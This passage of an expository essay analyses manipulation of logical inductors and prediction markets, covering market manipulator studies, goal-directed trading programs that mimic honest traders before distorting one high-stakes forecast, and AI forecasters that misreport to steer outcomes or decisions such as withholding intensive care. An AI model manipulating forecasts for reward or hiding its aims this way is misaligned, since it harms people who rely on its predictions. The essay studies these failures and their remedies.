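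A speaker also can't choose the final price of each sentence separately, because the final prices have to be consistent with one another. If arithmetic proves that φ implies ψ, the final price of ψ is at least that of φ. If it proves that exactly one of them is true, their final prices add up to 1.

These results leave a wide range of possible prices. Eisenstat's listener reaches the same final beliefs whatever the order of the theorems, but Garrabrant and colleagues prove nothing similar for logical inductors. The price of φ might settle at 0.2 if the speaker reveals the theorems in one order and at 0.8 if it reveals them in another. Both prices would meet the logical induction criterion, and because arithmetic neither proves nor refutes φ, no later theorem could show either price to be wrong.

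## Traders who gain from moving the price

In the previous section, a trader who bought low and sold high kept a manipulative speaker from moving the price. Traders can also manipulate the price themselves, if they are willing to lose money to influence people who read it. Economists have studied this problem in prediction markets, where people trade shares that pay out if an event happens.

### An expected manipulator

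The blogger Matt Yglesias objected that a market on climate change would attract coal and oil companies, which could afford to lose money there if doing so weakened support for clean energy laws. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Rah Price Manipulators* that such companies would make the prices more accurate. Other traders expect to win money by betting against them, which gives those traders a reason to research the question.

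*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) adapts Albert Kyle's standard model of trading, in which the people who set the price see only the total of all orders. Some orders come from informed traders and the rest are noise. When the total is higher than expected, the price-setters raise the price, because informed traders may have placed the extra orders.

Hanson and Oprea model a market with a manipulator who has a target price and whose dissatisfaction grows with the square of the price's distance from it. Suppose the other traders expect the manipulator to buy 100 shares. If it buys 100, the price doesn't change. If it buys 130, the price rises as it would for any 30 unexplained shares. If it buys none, the price falls, because the missing orders look like bad news. The manipulator therefore has to keep buying just to leave the price where it would have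 been without a manipulator.

In a simple version, the manipulator knows nothing special about the event and minimises its trading losses plus c × (price − target)². Write t for its target, t̄ for the target the others expect, and λ for the price change per unexpected share. Its order then exceeds the expected one by

c(t − t̄)/(1 + cλ).

Suppose the other traders expect the manipulator's target to be 70 cents when it is actually 80, and cλ is 1. The price then ends up 5 cents too high. If they had guessed the target correctly, the manipulator would have had no effect.

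The part of its order that they can't guess acts as noise. Noise hides the orders of informed traders, who can then buy more before the price catches up with them. In Kyle's model with N traders who know the asset's true value, each earns an average of σu/(√N × (N + 1)), and the price's typical error is σ/√(N + 1). Here σ is the standard deviation of the value and u that of the noise. Suppose σ is 20 cents and finding out the true value costs $50:

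| Noise (standard deviation) | Informed traders who can cover their costs | Typical error of the price |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 shares | 1 (a second would leave each with $47) | 14 cents |
| 3,000 shares | 4 (a fifth would leave each with $45) | 9 cents |

The improvement comes entirely from the three newcomers. With a fixed number of informed traders, the error doesn't depend on the noise. The argument therefore holds only if people can buy information. A similar model of online ratings, *reputation markets*, has the same condition. If users can pay for information, errors don't depend on how uncertain users are about the manipulator's intent.

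Hanson claims that the possibility of manipulation makes prices more accurate on average, though he accepts that any particular purchase by a manipulator raises the price if other traders think it might reflect real information. A commenter asked how traders could tell a manipulator from an insider with real information. They can't, so they discount the insider's trade along with the manipulator's. In the example above, an unexpected order for 1,000 shares moves the price by 10 cents when there is little noise and by less than 3 cents when there is a lot.

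The model also assumes that traders have no budget limits and that everyone knows how strongly the manipulator cares about the price. Neither assumption seems likely to hold when an oil company is trying to defeat a law.

### Manipulators in the laboratory

Hanson, Oprea and David Porter tested the idea in *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market* (2006). Participants traded an asset worth 0, 40 or 100, and each privately learned one value that it did not have. When it was worth 40, someone who knew it wasn't worth 0 would value it at 70 on average, and someone who knew it wasn't worth 100 would value it at 20. Together they had enough information to work out its true value.

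In some sessions, half the participants also earned more if the price was higher. These manipulators made higher offers, but the others changed the price at which they would accept a trade, and the market was no less accurate than without manipulators. The others could compensate only because they had some idea which way the manipulators would push the price.

*Can Manipulators Mislead Market Observers?* added people who didn't trade and had to forecast the asset's value from the price alone. Some traders had a stake in those forecasts and tried to influence them through the price, but the study found no evidence that this made the forecasts less accurate.

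In *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, however, Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) found that manipulators with plenty of money and no aim other than manipulation could destroy the information in the price and mislead the people who relied on it. Porter worked on both this experiment and the 2006 one, so the results probably differ because of the manipulators' resources rather than how the researchers ran their markets.

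Knowing that a market may contain manipulators can also lead to worse decisions. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) studied managers who used a market price to choose a policy. The managers made too little use of the information in the price when manipulators were in the market. Suspicion alone had a similar effect and led to worse policies even when nobody was manipulating the price. Someone who wants to prevent a decision may therefore succeed just by being suspected of manipulation.

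### Random bets on 817 markets

In these laboratory markets, a few people traded an artificial asset for a short time. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran their experiment on Manifold, a website where about 10,000 active users bet on politics, wars, sport and artificial intelligence. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. They placed one bet per market in the first group to raise the price by 5 percentage points, one per market in the second to lower it by 5 points, and none in the third.

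Manifold used its own currency, which users could turn into charitable donations at 100 units to the dollar. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded markets that would have cost more than 200 units to move, so no bet cost more than about two dollars. The markets had an average of 27 traders at the time.

| Time since the bets | Gap between raised and lowered markets | Share of the gap that had disappeared |
|---|---|---|
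| None | 10 points | – |
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

The last row includes markets that had already closed. Among those still open, 41 per cent of the gap had disappeared.

A 2004 review by Wolfers and Zitzewitz concluded that manipulation hardly affects prices except for a short time. Rasooly and Rozzi explain the difference with a model of cautious traders with limited money who disagree with one another. In one simulation, eleven traders hold beliefs spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, and an outsider pushes the price from 50 to 55. The traders bet against the change, but each risks only a little more money, so the price moves only about 40 per cent of the way back. If traders fully adopt the market price as their own belief, it doesn't move back at all.

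The manipulator also expects to lose much less than they spend. In that simulated market, moving the price from 50 to 55 means buying 201 shares for about 106 units. If the event has a 50 per cent chance, those shares are worth about 100.5 units on average, so the expected loss is only about 5 units.

Some markets recovered faster than others. The next table gives the share of the gap that disappeared within a week. For the last four features, it compares markets at or above the median with those below it.

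| Feature | Markets with more of it | Other markets |
|---|---|---|
| Same question on Metaculus, another forecasting site | 47% | 23% |
| Trading in the past 24 hours | 51% | 19% |
| Number of traders | 33% | 17% |
| Total volume of trading | 31% | 19% |
| Comments | 31% | 16% |

All of these differences are in the direction the model predicts, but only the one for recent trading is significant at the 5 per cent level. A forecast on another site presumably helps because traders can compare the price with it. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, only 37 per cent of the gap disappeared within a week.

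When Manifold introduced a currency that users could exchange for dollars, Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment on 110 markets, with shifts of 4 points up or down at an average cost of $15.72. The initial 8-point gap between the raised and lowered markets shrank considerably, perhaps faster than in the earlier experiment, but the raised markets stayed higher on all six days with full data.

At least for small markets, these results count against the common belief that other traders will quickly undo any manipulation. They don't refute Hanson and Oprea, because traders in that model know that a manipulator may be present, while Manifold's users had no reason to suspect that anyone was placing random bets.

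### Prices that newspapers quote

Larger markets cost more to move, but more people rely on them. *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) matched 173.7 million trades on the betting site Polymarket to news articles that quoted its odds. It found 44,976 occasions when one-sided trading moved a price by at least 5 points. In the days after such a move, news articles cited the market about 33 per cent more often than usual.

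Ibrahim and Zaki then took the money needed to move a market 5 points and divided it by the chance that the news would cite that market within a week. For example, a market that takes $50,000 to move and has a 5 per cent chance of being cited gives a figure of $1 million. The figure was between $0.7 million and $1.0 million for obscure and prominent markets alike, because the markets that take little money to move are rarely cited. It measures the money a manipulator would have to trade with, most of which they might get back. Ibrahim and Zaki don't claim that anyone was manipulating these markets, and the same news may have caused both the trades and the articles.

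In 2024, a French trader bet $45 million on Donald Trump's election and temporarily raised the odds. Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, simulated such a "whale", a trader with far more money than the others and a biased view. It shifted the price in proportion to its share of the money in the market, and the shift lasted longer when the others learned slowly or followed the price. (Traders can also tamper with the outcome that settles a bet, as *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) found on Polymarket.)

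### Goal-directed programs among the traders

No wealthy outsider can join the published logical induction algorithm, but some of the programs it uses as traders may simulate an agent that reasons about the world and has goals. Paul Christiano, who helped develop reflective oracles, raised this worry in a comment on Benson-Tilsen's *Open problem*. Such a trader might work out that somebody uses the prices to make decisions, and predict badly to influence those decisions.

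An example shows where this influence comes from. Agent A wants a rocket that reaches Neptune, and simulates an alien engineer, B, to get a design. B also wants the rocket to get there, but wants it to carry robots that serve B's goals. A values a successful rocket at 1 and loses 0.1 if it carries the robots, while B gains 0.1 from them. Working designs are easy to recognise but very hard to find. Finding one is like finding a file whose digital fingerprint begins with 100 binary zeros, which would take about 2^100 guesses.

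B knows two working designs, one with robots and one without, and gives A the one with robots. A can see the robots, but accepts the design because 0.9 is better than looking for another and almost certainly failing. B can influence A only because B knows something that A doesn't. If A knew both designs, it would choose the one without robots and ignore B.

This is odd if A is an ideal agent, because A runs the computation in which B works everything out, so one would expect A to be able to use whatever B learns. A logical inductor, however, learns what its traders have established only through their bets, and a trader may establish a fact long before the prices reflect it. Benson-Tilsen notes that traders learn many logical facts "behind the scenes", and that one can't use the inductor to find out what it would have believed if a finished computation had come out differently.

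A better algorithm might use every fact that any part of it computes, so the traders would have no private information. Nobody has shown how to build one. Building one would be impossible if the most efficient way to discover some facts were to simulate agents with other goals and there were no way to extract what those agents learned. Even if such an algorithm is possible, extracting everything the traders know may make it much slower.

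Christiano has made a related argument about Solomonoff induction, which considers every program that might have produced its observations. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* describes the natural objection that an ideal predictor's beliefs should follow the evidence. On this view, if the predictor takes the possibility of such hidden agents seriously, we should too, and nobody has manipulated it. The author later moved some way towards Christiano's view. The objection is weaker for logical inductors, because a trader that expects to lose its bet is not expressing a belief about the sentence.

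To gain from moving the price, a trader has to work out a lot within its time limit: that someone is reading the prices, what they will do with them and which sentences matter. The algorithm rewards profit, so it doesn't favour traders with such plans, but it doesn't penalise them until they make a losing bet.

### What a limited budget prevents

A trader with a limited budget can't distort prices at a loss forever. We can calculate how much damage it can do in a simplified market where every trader divides all its money between "true" and "false" in proportion to its beliefs. The price in this market is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their money. Suppose a manipulator starts with 30 per cent of the money and honest traders have the rest. On three questions in a row, the honest traders give the right answer a probability of 90 per cent, and the manipulator bets as if it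 were 10 per cent.

| Question | Manipulator's share of the money | Price of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 66% |
| Second | 4.5% | 86% |
| Third | 0.5% | 89.6% |

The manipulator first distorts the price by 24 points, but it loses most of its money doing so and has almost no effect by the third question.

The manipulator's total effect on prices has an exact limit, however many questions there are. The prices of the right answers, multiplied together, always come to at least 70 per cent of the product of the honest traders' probabilities for those answers, because the honest traders started with 70 per cent of the money. Here the three prices multiply to 0.51, and the honest traders' probabilities to 0.73. The manipulator can spend its 30 per cent on a few large distortions or many tiny ones, but it can spend that money only once.

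However, the limit does not account for how important each question is. This manipulator could lower the price of the right answer to one question from 90 to 63 per cent by betting everything on the wrong answer. If it had 90 per cent of the money, it could lower the price to 9 per cent.

Early forecasts are vulnerable to manipulation because, before any bets have been settled, a trader's influence depends on its starting weight. In the published algorithm, that weight depends on the trader's place in the list of programs, and nothing ensures that honest programs come before manipulative ones.

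Rare questions with high stakes are exposed even after a long run. The manipulator can copy the honest traders on every ordinary question. It then wins and loses exactly as they do, so after ten thousand questions it still has 30 per cent of the money and a record as good as theirs. It can spend that money on the one question it cares about. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes such a question. People ask a predictor what someone in a sealed room will write after a year of thinking, and act on the forecast straight away. The predictor sees the real answer a year later, when the manipulator's loss no longer helps anyone. (If the answer never arrives, as with the untaken action in the 5-and-10 problem, the manipulator doesn't lose anything.)

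A logical inductor resists manipulation better when the manipulator distorts a whole series of forecasts. If a fast program can recognise the series and learn the outcomes, some trader can bet against the manipulator each time and grow richer, as with the paradoxical sentences. This doesn't protect a single forecast, because the criterion of Garrabrant and colleagues allows absurd prices on any one day. Christiano concludes that we can't trust an inductor's judgement, even approximately, at any finite time, including after it has had more than enough time to take account of every logical fact we know.

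### Using knowledge of the manipulator's aim

In Hanson and Oprea's model, traders who know the manipulator's target can cancel the manipulator's effect completely, and uncertainty about the target makes new research profitable. A logical inductor mostly lacks the second benefit. Its list of trading programs and their time limits are fixed in advance, so a manipulator's losses can only make existing traders richer, not give any trader more computing time. A trader whose code already contains the manipulator's aim could bet against the manipulator, but on a single important question this helps only if that trader is already rich.

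A person reading the price can correct it directly. Suppose the price in the simplified market is 66 per cent, and the reader knows that a manipulator has 30 per cent of the money but not which way it is pushing the price. The honest traders' probability could then be anywhere from 51 to 94 per cent. If the reader knows that the manipulator wants a low price, the range narrows to between 66 and 94 per cent. To recover the honest traders' probability of 90 per cent, the reader must also know that the manipulator is betting as if the probability were 10 per cent.

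A logical inductor computes how much each trader has left to bet, so the reader could look this up. The trader's aim is harder to find. The reader would have to work it out from the trader's code, and a manipulator that has so far copied the honest traders has made the same bets as they have.

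## Forecasters rewarded for accuracy when forecasts change outcomes

The manipulators in the previous section accepted losses to move a price. A forecaster rewarded only for accuracy may also distort a forecast, because the forecast can change the outcome and make it easier to predict. This incentive could affect human experts whose pay depends on their record and AI models trained to predict.

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a payment. It is proper if an expert who believes an event has probability q can't get a higher average score than by reporting q, and strictly proper if every other report scores lower. Under the quadratic rule, an expert who reports p loses (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. If the true chance is q, the average loss is

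q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term measures the expert's error. The second measures how unpredictable the event is, and ranges from 0.25 for a fair coin to 0 for an event whose outcome is certain. An expert who can't affect q can only reduce the first term, and does so by reporting p = q. If the forecast changes q, the expert can also reduce the second term.

### Overshooting

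Suppose an expert publishes a probability p that a concert will sell out, and fans who expect it to sell out hurry to buy tickets. The actual probability is then given by the reaction function 0.3 + 0.5p, so only a forecast of 60 per cent matches it.

| Forecast | Resulting chance of selling out | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0.30 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.22 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

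The expert does best by reporting 100 per cent, although the concert then sells out only 80 per cent of the time. The error adds 0.04 to the loss, but the loss from the event's unpredictability falls from 0.24 to 0.16.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that other scoring rules have the same problem. For any strictly proper rule and any forecast strictly between 0 and 1, there is a reaction function for which that forecast is the only fixed point but another forecast scores higher. The paper also proves that, under mild conditions, the highest-scoring forecast for a smooth reaction function chosen at random is almost never a fixed point, unless it gives some outcome a probability of 0.

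The concert example shows why. Raising the forecast from 60 to 61 per cent reduces the unpredictability by about 0.001 but adds only 0.000025 to the error term, because the error is small and the rule squares it.

Oesterheld and colleagues also limit how far the expert will go. With the quadratic rule and two outcomes, the gap between the best report p and the resulting chance is at most

(slope of the reaction function) × |p − 1/2|.

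If the slope never exceeds 0.2, the report is at most 10 percentage points from the chance it produces, and at most 12.5 points from the fixed point. The logarithmic rule, which scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, has a tighter limit of about 4.5 points for the same slope. These limits shrink to zero as the forecast's influence on the outcome does.

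The gap between forecast and outcome can also shrink when the forecast strongly influences the outcome. Suppose the reaction function is 0.06 + 0.9p, which again has its only fixed point at 60 per cent. The expert still reports 100 per cent, and the concert sells out 96 per cent of the time. The forecast is only 4 points off, but the chance of selling out is 36 points higher than if the expert had reported 60 per cent.

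With two outcomes, a special scoring rule can make the gap arbitrarily small if a limit on the slope is known. But every such rule rewards accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one half. With three outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the gap arbitrarily small, and the unavoidable error is roughly proportional to the forecast's influence when that influence is small.

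They also simulated 948 random linear reactions with five possible outcomes, using the quadratic rule. On average, the best report was 0.10 away from the resulting probabilities and 0.15 away from the fixed point, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences.

### Several forecasts that would come true

In another of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The chance of a run is

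p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

so forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent would all come true. Depositors would presumably prefer the first, but all three are equally honest.

At a fixed point, the forecast p equals the event's probability, so the expected quadratic loss is p(1 − p). This is 0.09 at 10 per cent, 0.24 at 60 per cent and 0.09 at 90 per cent, so an expert restricted to these three forecasts would reject 60 per cent and be indifferent between the other two. When there are two outcomes, a fixed point that lies between two others never has the best expected score under a strictly proper rule.

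Without that restriction, the expert does best by announcing that a run is certain. The chance of a run is then 94.6 per cent and the loss is 0.054, compared with 0.078 for the best low forecast of about 3 per cent. The expert prefers the high forecast because near-certain failure is easier to predict than probable survival, not because they want the bank to fail.

A predictor behaves differently if its training moves each new forecast towards the last outcome and ignores the last forecast's effect on that outcome. A forecast of 50 per cent leads to a chance of 47.6 per cent, so the forecasts drift down towards 10. A forecast of 70 per cent leads to a chance of 71.8 per cent, so they drift up towards 90. The forecasts end up matching the chances they produce, but the starting forecast determines whether the bank is likely to survive.

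Oesterheld and colleagues consider this kind of training safer because it doesn't search for the most predictable outcome. But if developers train many versions of a model and keep the one with the best record, they select for versions that make the world easier to predict, even if no version's training selected for this.

*Predictors as Agents* originally claimed that ordinary training for accuracy would lead a powerful predictor to choose whichever fixed point it scored best on, but the paper now opens with a retraction. Suppose a model gives outcome A a 70 per cent chance and outcome B 30 per cent, and the world follows its forecast. A then makes up 70 per cent of the model's training data. The model gets better at predicting the details of both outcomes, but training doesn't push it towards B, even if B is easier to predict. The retraction seems right for a model that learns only by matching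 what it observes, but it doesn't cover a model that compares possible forecasts by their expected scores before choosing one.

A logical inductor isn't biased toward predictable outcomes either. Its search for prices doesn't depend on how uncertain the outcome would be. A trader who seeks only profit also gains nothing from certainty itself, since a fairly priced share breaks even on average whatever the probability.

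The logical induction criterion would therefore allow prices near any of the three fixed points for a series of programs that reacted as the depositors do. *Logical inductors in multistable situations* explains that which one the published algorithm selects depends on the weights it gives to different trading programs. Nobody chose those weights with the bank in mind, which removes one motive for a harmful forecast without making a harmless one more likely.

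Real prediction markets come close to this only if every trader is small. Oesterheld and colleagues model a market that pays each trader by a proper scoring rule and whose price is the average of the traders' forecasts, weighted by capital. A trader's incentive to misreport is proportional to its share of the capital. With the quadratic rule and a slope of 0.5, a trader with 1 per cent of the capital would misreport by at most a quarter of a percentage point. A trader with most of the capital has nearly the same incentives as a lone expert.

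### Answers that nobody reads

One can also ask the expert about an outcome that its forecast can't influence. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a "counterfactual oracle", an AI that answers questions as if nobody would read the answers. On a small, random share of occasions, the system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the answer automatically. Otherwise, the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero before anyone reads the answer.

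The oracle can earn a reward only when its answer has no effect. It therefore does best by reporting what it expects to happen if the answer stays hidden. It has only one such expectation, so it doesn't have to choose among fixed points.

The answers people do read may be wrong, because they predict what would happen if nobody read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a forecast became public, the company's profit was 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a public forecast of 6, and only a forecast of 10.5 would have come true. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for public ones.

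Users sometimes want a forecast of what would happen if no forecast were published. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want warnings that turn out false because people act on them. If the bank would have a 20 per cent chance of a run without any forecast, publishing 20 per cent would lower it to 15.8. The forecast would be about 4 points too high, but the oracle would have had no incentive to choose it for its effect.

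The occasions when the answer is hidden have to be realistic. An oracle can't usefully say whether a medical treatment works unless doctors sometimes give the treatment when the oracle's answer is hidden. Users also have to avoid asking a second oracle the same question when the first one's answer is hidden. The first oracle could foresee this and would then predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* likewise warns that the design's safety depends on how several oracles interact.

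### Forecasts for each action

A decision maker usually needs to know what would happen under each option, and an expert can provide this with conditional forecasts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) illustrates this with a simplified epidemic. Policy makers impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above one half. There are many cases without distancing and few with it.

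No forecast is right, because policy makers impose distancing only if the expert puts the chance that cases will soar above 50 per cent. Distancing then keeps cases low, whereas without it they soar. The policy makers have the same effect as the do-the-opposite opponent, although they are only trying to protect people.

Now suppose the expert says that there will certainly be many cases without distancing, and that there will be few with it. The policy makers choose distancing and there are few cases, as forecast. The forecast for no distancing is also true, since cases would have soared without it. The expert didn't have to know how policy makers would react, unlike the election forecaster, who had to solve for a fixed point.

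This works because the forecast affects the epidemic only through the policy, which the condition specifies. If people also stayed at home after reading an alarming forecast, the number of cases without official distancing would depend on the forecast again. Boeken and colleagues prove that if one knows only which variables affect which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only when the condition blocks every route from the forecast to the outcome.

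The list of actions therefore has to be detailed enough. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of a diner who asks an expert for a forecast for each restaurant but not for each dish. By predicting that the diner won't enjoy the meal at a certain restaurant, the expert might lead them to order something cheap there and not enjoy it.

### An expert who steers the decision

Conditional forecasts solve the epidemic problem if the expert is honest, but an expert rewarded for accuracy may not be. Hudson describes an intensive care unit that can give patients extra care. For one type of patient, the chance of death is 90 per cent without extra care and 20 per cent with it.

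Suppose the hospital first asks for a single forecast and gives extra care when it is above 70 per cent. An expert who maximises the score reports exactly 70 per cent. The patients then get no extra care, and 90 per cent of them die. The expert cannot forecast this predictable outcome more accurately, because any forecast above 70 per cent would trigger extra care.

Suppose the hospital instead asks for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without, and chooses the option with the lower forecast chance of death. If the expert is honest, the hospital gives extra care, and the expert's average loss under the quadratic rule is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If the expert falsely says that 95 per cent would die with extra care, the hospital withholds it. The expert correctly forecasts that 90 per cent will die without it, so the average loss is only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The false forecast is never tested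 because the hospital doesn't give extra care, just as an agent's forecasts for actions it never takes are never tested.

Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that if a decision maker always picks the option that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that a single expert will lead them to the best option.

The hospital could sometimes choose at random, as Chen and colleagues proposed in 2011. If it withheld extra care from a random 1 per cent of patients, it would multiply the expert's score by 100 in those cases and by 100/99 in the others. Each option would then count equally in the expert's average score, so the expert would gain nothing by steering the decision. But some of the patients denied extra care would die as a result.

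The hospital could also pay the expert for each survivor. The expert would then want the hospital to choose extra care, but could exaggerate its benefits without penalty. Boeken and colleagues fix this by adding a bonus for accuracy that is too small for the expert to gain from causing a worse decision. Survival differs by 70 percentage points in this example, so a bonus of up to half the payment for a survivor would be safe. The hospital needs to know roughly how much its options differ and put a value on every outcome. When a decision has many kinds of consequences, valuing the outcomes may be harder than making the forecast.

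Another of their repairs removes the reward for predictability. If the same forecasts apply to many patients, the hospital can compare the forecast death rate with the actual one and penalise only the difference, after correcting for chance. An honest expert then expects a loss of zero whichever option the hospital chooses. The expert no longer gains by lying about extra care, but there is still no penalty for the lie if no patient receives that care.

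### Two experts in competition

Hudson's solution is to ask at least two experts and pay each for being more accurate than the others. With two experts, each receives their own score minus the other's, so the payments always add up to zero. If both are honest, both get zero whatever the hospital does. If the hospital chose a more predictable option, both scores would improve equally and the difference would stay the same.

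In the main version, when the experts disagree, the hospital believes the more favourable forecast for each option and then picks the option that looks best. Suppose both experts say that 95 per cent of patients would die with extra care. If one of them switches to the true figure of 20 per cent, the hospital gives extra care. The honest expert's loss is 0.16 and the other's is 0.7225, so the honest expert wins the difference, 0.5625.

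Understating the risk doesn't help an expert either. If one expert says that only 5 per cent of patients would die without extra care, the hospital withholds it, and a rival who said 90 per cent wins 0.7225.

Hudson proves that in every Nash equilibrium the decision maker takes the best action and all the experts forecast it honestly. Among scoring rules that treat outcomes, actions and experts alike, only such zero-sum rules can achieve this. Forecasts for rejected options may still be wrong, but not by too much, because another expert could exploit a large error. Suppose partial care would leave 30 per cent of patients dead and one expert forecasts 100. The other could forecast 19 per cent, making partial care look better than full care, and win with an error of 11 points against 70.

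The proof assumes that every expert knows the true probabilities. An expert who knows more than the rival about one option expects to win by more if the hospital chooses it, so the expert may again benefit from steering the decision. The hospital would also follow the most favourable forecast even if every other expert disagreed, so one honest but overoptimistic expert could lead it into an irreversible mistake. Averaging the forecasts reduces that expert's influence, and the theorem still holds with two experts if the decision maker's preferences meet a standard consistency condition. With three or more, all of them might understate the best option, and no single expert could change the average enough to get it chosen.

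Hudson tested the method in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, and designed the training so that each model could improve its score by influencing the decision. Models trained in the ordinary way became more accurate about the action taken. Their accuracy across all actions improved early on but then fell sharply, and the decisions stopped getting better. Models trained to beat a copy of themselves kept improving on both measures.

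The method also reduced manipulation that a model had already learned. It worked faster when the two copies made slightly different forecasts, even though the theorem assumes that the experts have the same information. The experiment doesn't show what would happen with experts who have different sources or who have an interest in the decision beyond their scores.

A logical inductor's traders also compete, but the agent in the 5-and-10 problem relied on a price that mostly reflected the richest trader's forecast. If it had instead believed the most favourable forecast for each action, one trader with little money who predicted 10 dollars could have persuaded it to take the 10. A trader who falsely predicted a million could have done the same, and on the first day the agent would have had no track record to show which trader was accurate.

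## False inputs and tampered hardware

None of the reasoners discussed so far gives the predictor a false statement or tampers with the machine it runs on, and the theorems about logical inductors assume that nobody does.

### What the theorems assume

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor exists for any computable deductive process, even one that lists falsehoods. Most of their other results also assume a consistent theory, such as Peano arithmetic, and a deductive process that eventually rules out every world that conflicts with the theory, and no others. The process must therefore list only sentences that follow from the theory, and its list must eventually imply everything the theory proves. For results about programs, the theory must also prove the correct output of each computation and no other output.

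The theorems also apply only if the algorithm runs exactly as written and each day's prices are read after the search for them has finished. Someone who reads the memory halfway through the search sees a candidate price at which the pool of traders might still make a large profit. The algorithm is so slow that someone with a deadline may have only this unfinished price to use, and a rival could cause this just by keeping the machine busy.

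### A false sentence that fits the record

A program M can search for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic and stop if it finds one. If arithmetic is consistent, M runs forever, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem arithmetic can't prove this. Someone could therefore add "M eventually stops" to the record without causing a contradiction.

The price of "M eventually stops" then tends to 1. The record also accumulates proofs that M hasn't stopped after a thousand steps, after a million steps, and so on, so for any given number of steps, the price of "M takes longer than that to stop" also tends to 1. No trader can profit by betting against M stopping, because M stops in every world that fits the record.

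A theorem called closure under conditioning shows that such an inductor is otherwise in good order. Let ψ be any sentence consistent with the theory. The conditional price of φ given ψ on day n is

Pₙ(φ | ψ) = Pₙ(φ and ψ) / Pₙ(ψ),

with a cap at 1. (Early prices may need the cap. If "φ and ψ" costs 0.12 and ψ costs 0.01, the ratio is 1,200 per cent.) Garrabrant and colleagues prove that these conditional prices form a logical inductor for the theory with ψ added as an axiom. The proof uses conditional bets like those in the 5-and-10 problem. If a trader could exploit the conditional prices, another trader could exploit the original ones by making the same bets void whenever ψ is false.

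The conditional prices therefore converge, become consistent with one another and quickly reflect patterns whether ψ is true or false, so nobody could detect a false ψ by looking for disorder in the prices.

A liar can also manipulate the inductor faster than the truthful speaker who chose which theorems to reveal. Suppose the inductor gives a false sentence x a probability of 20 per cent and an unrelated sentence t a probability of 1 per cent, and arithmetic can't refute x. The liar adds "x or t". If the inductor conditions on this, the probability of x rises to 0.2/0.208, or 96 per cent. A truthful speaker who halved the odds against x with each theorem would need seven theorems to raise it that far.

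Lies about the physical world are easier still, because the inductor can't disprove them with arithmetic. Suppose a program goes left whenever the price of "left" is below 0.8, and right otherwise. Its code is secret, so the inductor relies on a log of its outputs, in which the owner writes "left" every day. The price of "left" tends to 1, so the program eventually goes right every day. From then on, the forecast is always wrong but matches the log, and a trader who bet on "right" would lose because the log settles the bets. With an honest log, the price would have tended to 0.8.

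The deductive process only adds sentences, so nobody can withdraw a lie after discovering it. Because logical inductors are closed under conditioning, the operator can instead leave doubtful reports out of the deductive process and use prices conditional on them. If a report turns out to be false, the operator drops that condition and still has a sound inductor. The closure theorem also covers an infinite list of reports, provided that a fast program can generate the list and that the reports are consistent with the theory and one another.

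Alternatively, the operator could record "the log entry for Tuesday is 'left'", which is true even if the program went right. The inductor would then need other evidence about the program to learn how much to trust the log.

### An input that contradicts earlier ones

A false statement about the output of a program that finishes will eventually contradict the rest of the record, because the deductive process will run the program. Suppose someone adds "program Q outputs 1" to the record on day 10, and on day 1,000,000 the deductive process proves that Q doesn't output 1. Some worlds make everything in the record true before day 1,000,000, but none do once the proof is added.

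This makes every market satisfy the logical induction criterion. A trader exploits a market only if its possible gains are unlimited, counting only the worlds that are still possible. If no worlds are left after a certain day, there are only finitely many values to consider, so the gains have an upper limit. No trader can then exploit any market, even one that prices "1+1=2" at zero forever.

The formal guarantee does not hold even on the first day, because the criterion applies to the whole infinite sequence of prices. In practice, the published algorithm would probably behave normally until the contradiction appeared. Its rule for traders' budgets would then stop working, because it limits their losses only in worlds that are still possible.

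A program can check each new sentence and reject any that contradicts the record by the logic of "and", "or" and "not" alone. This filter would prevent the collapse, but it would favour whichever sentence came first. If "Q outputs 1" were already in the record, the filter would reject the correct result on day 1,000,000, and the inductor would stay wrong about Q permanently. The record would also no longer prove the correct output of every program, which the results about self-knowledge and paradoxical sentences require.

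In mathematics, requiring a proof is a better defence. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest picturing the deductive process as mathematicians submitting machine-checked proofs to a curated database. If the checker works, nobody can add a false theorem. This defence isn't available for temperature readings or log entries, which don't come with proofs.

### Theorems that never arrive

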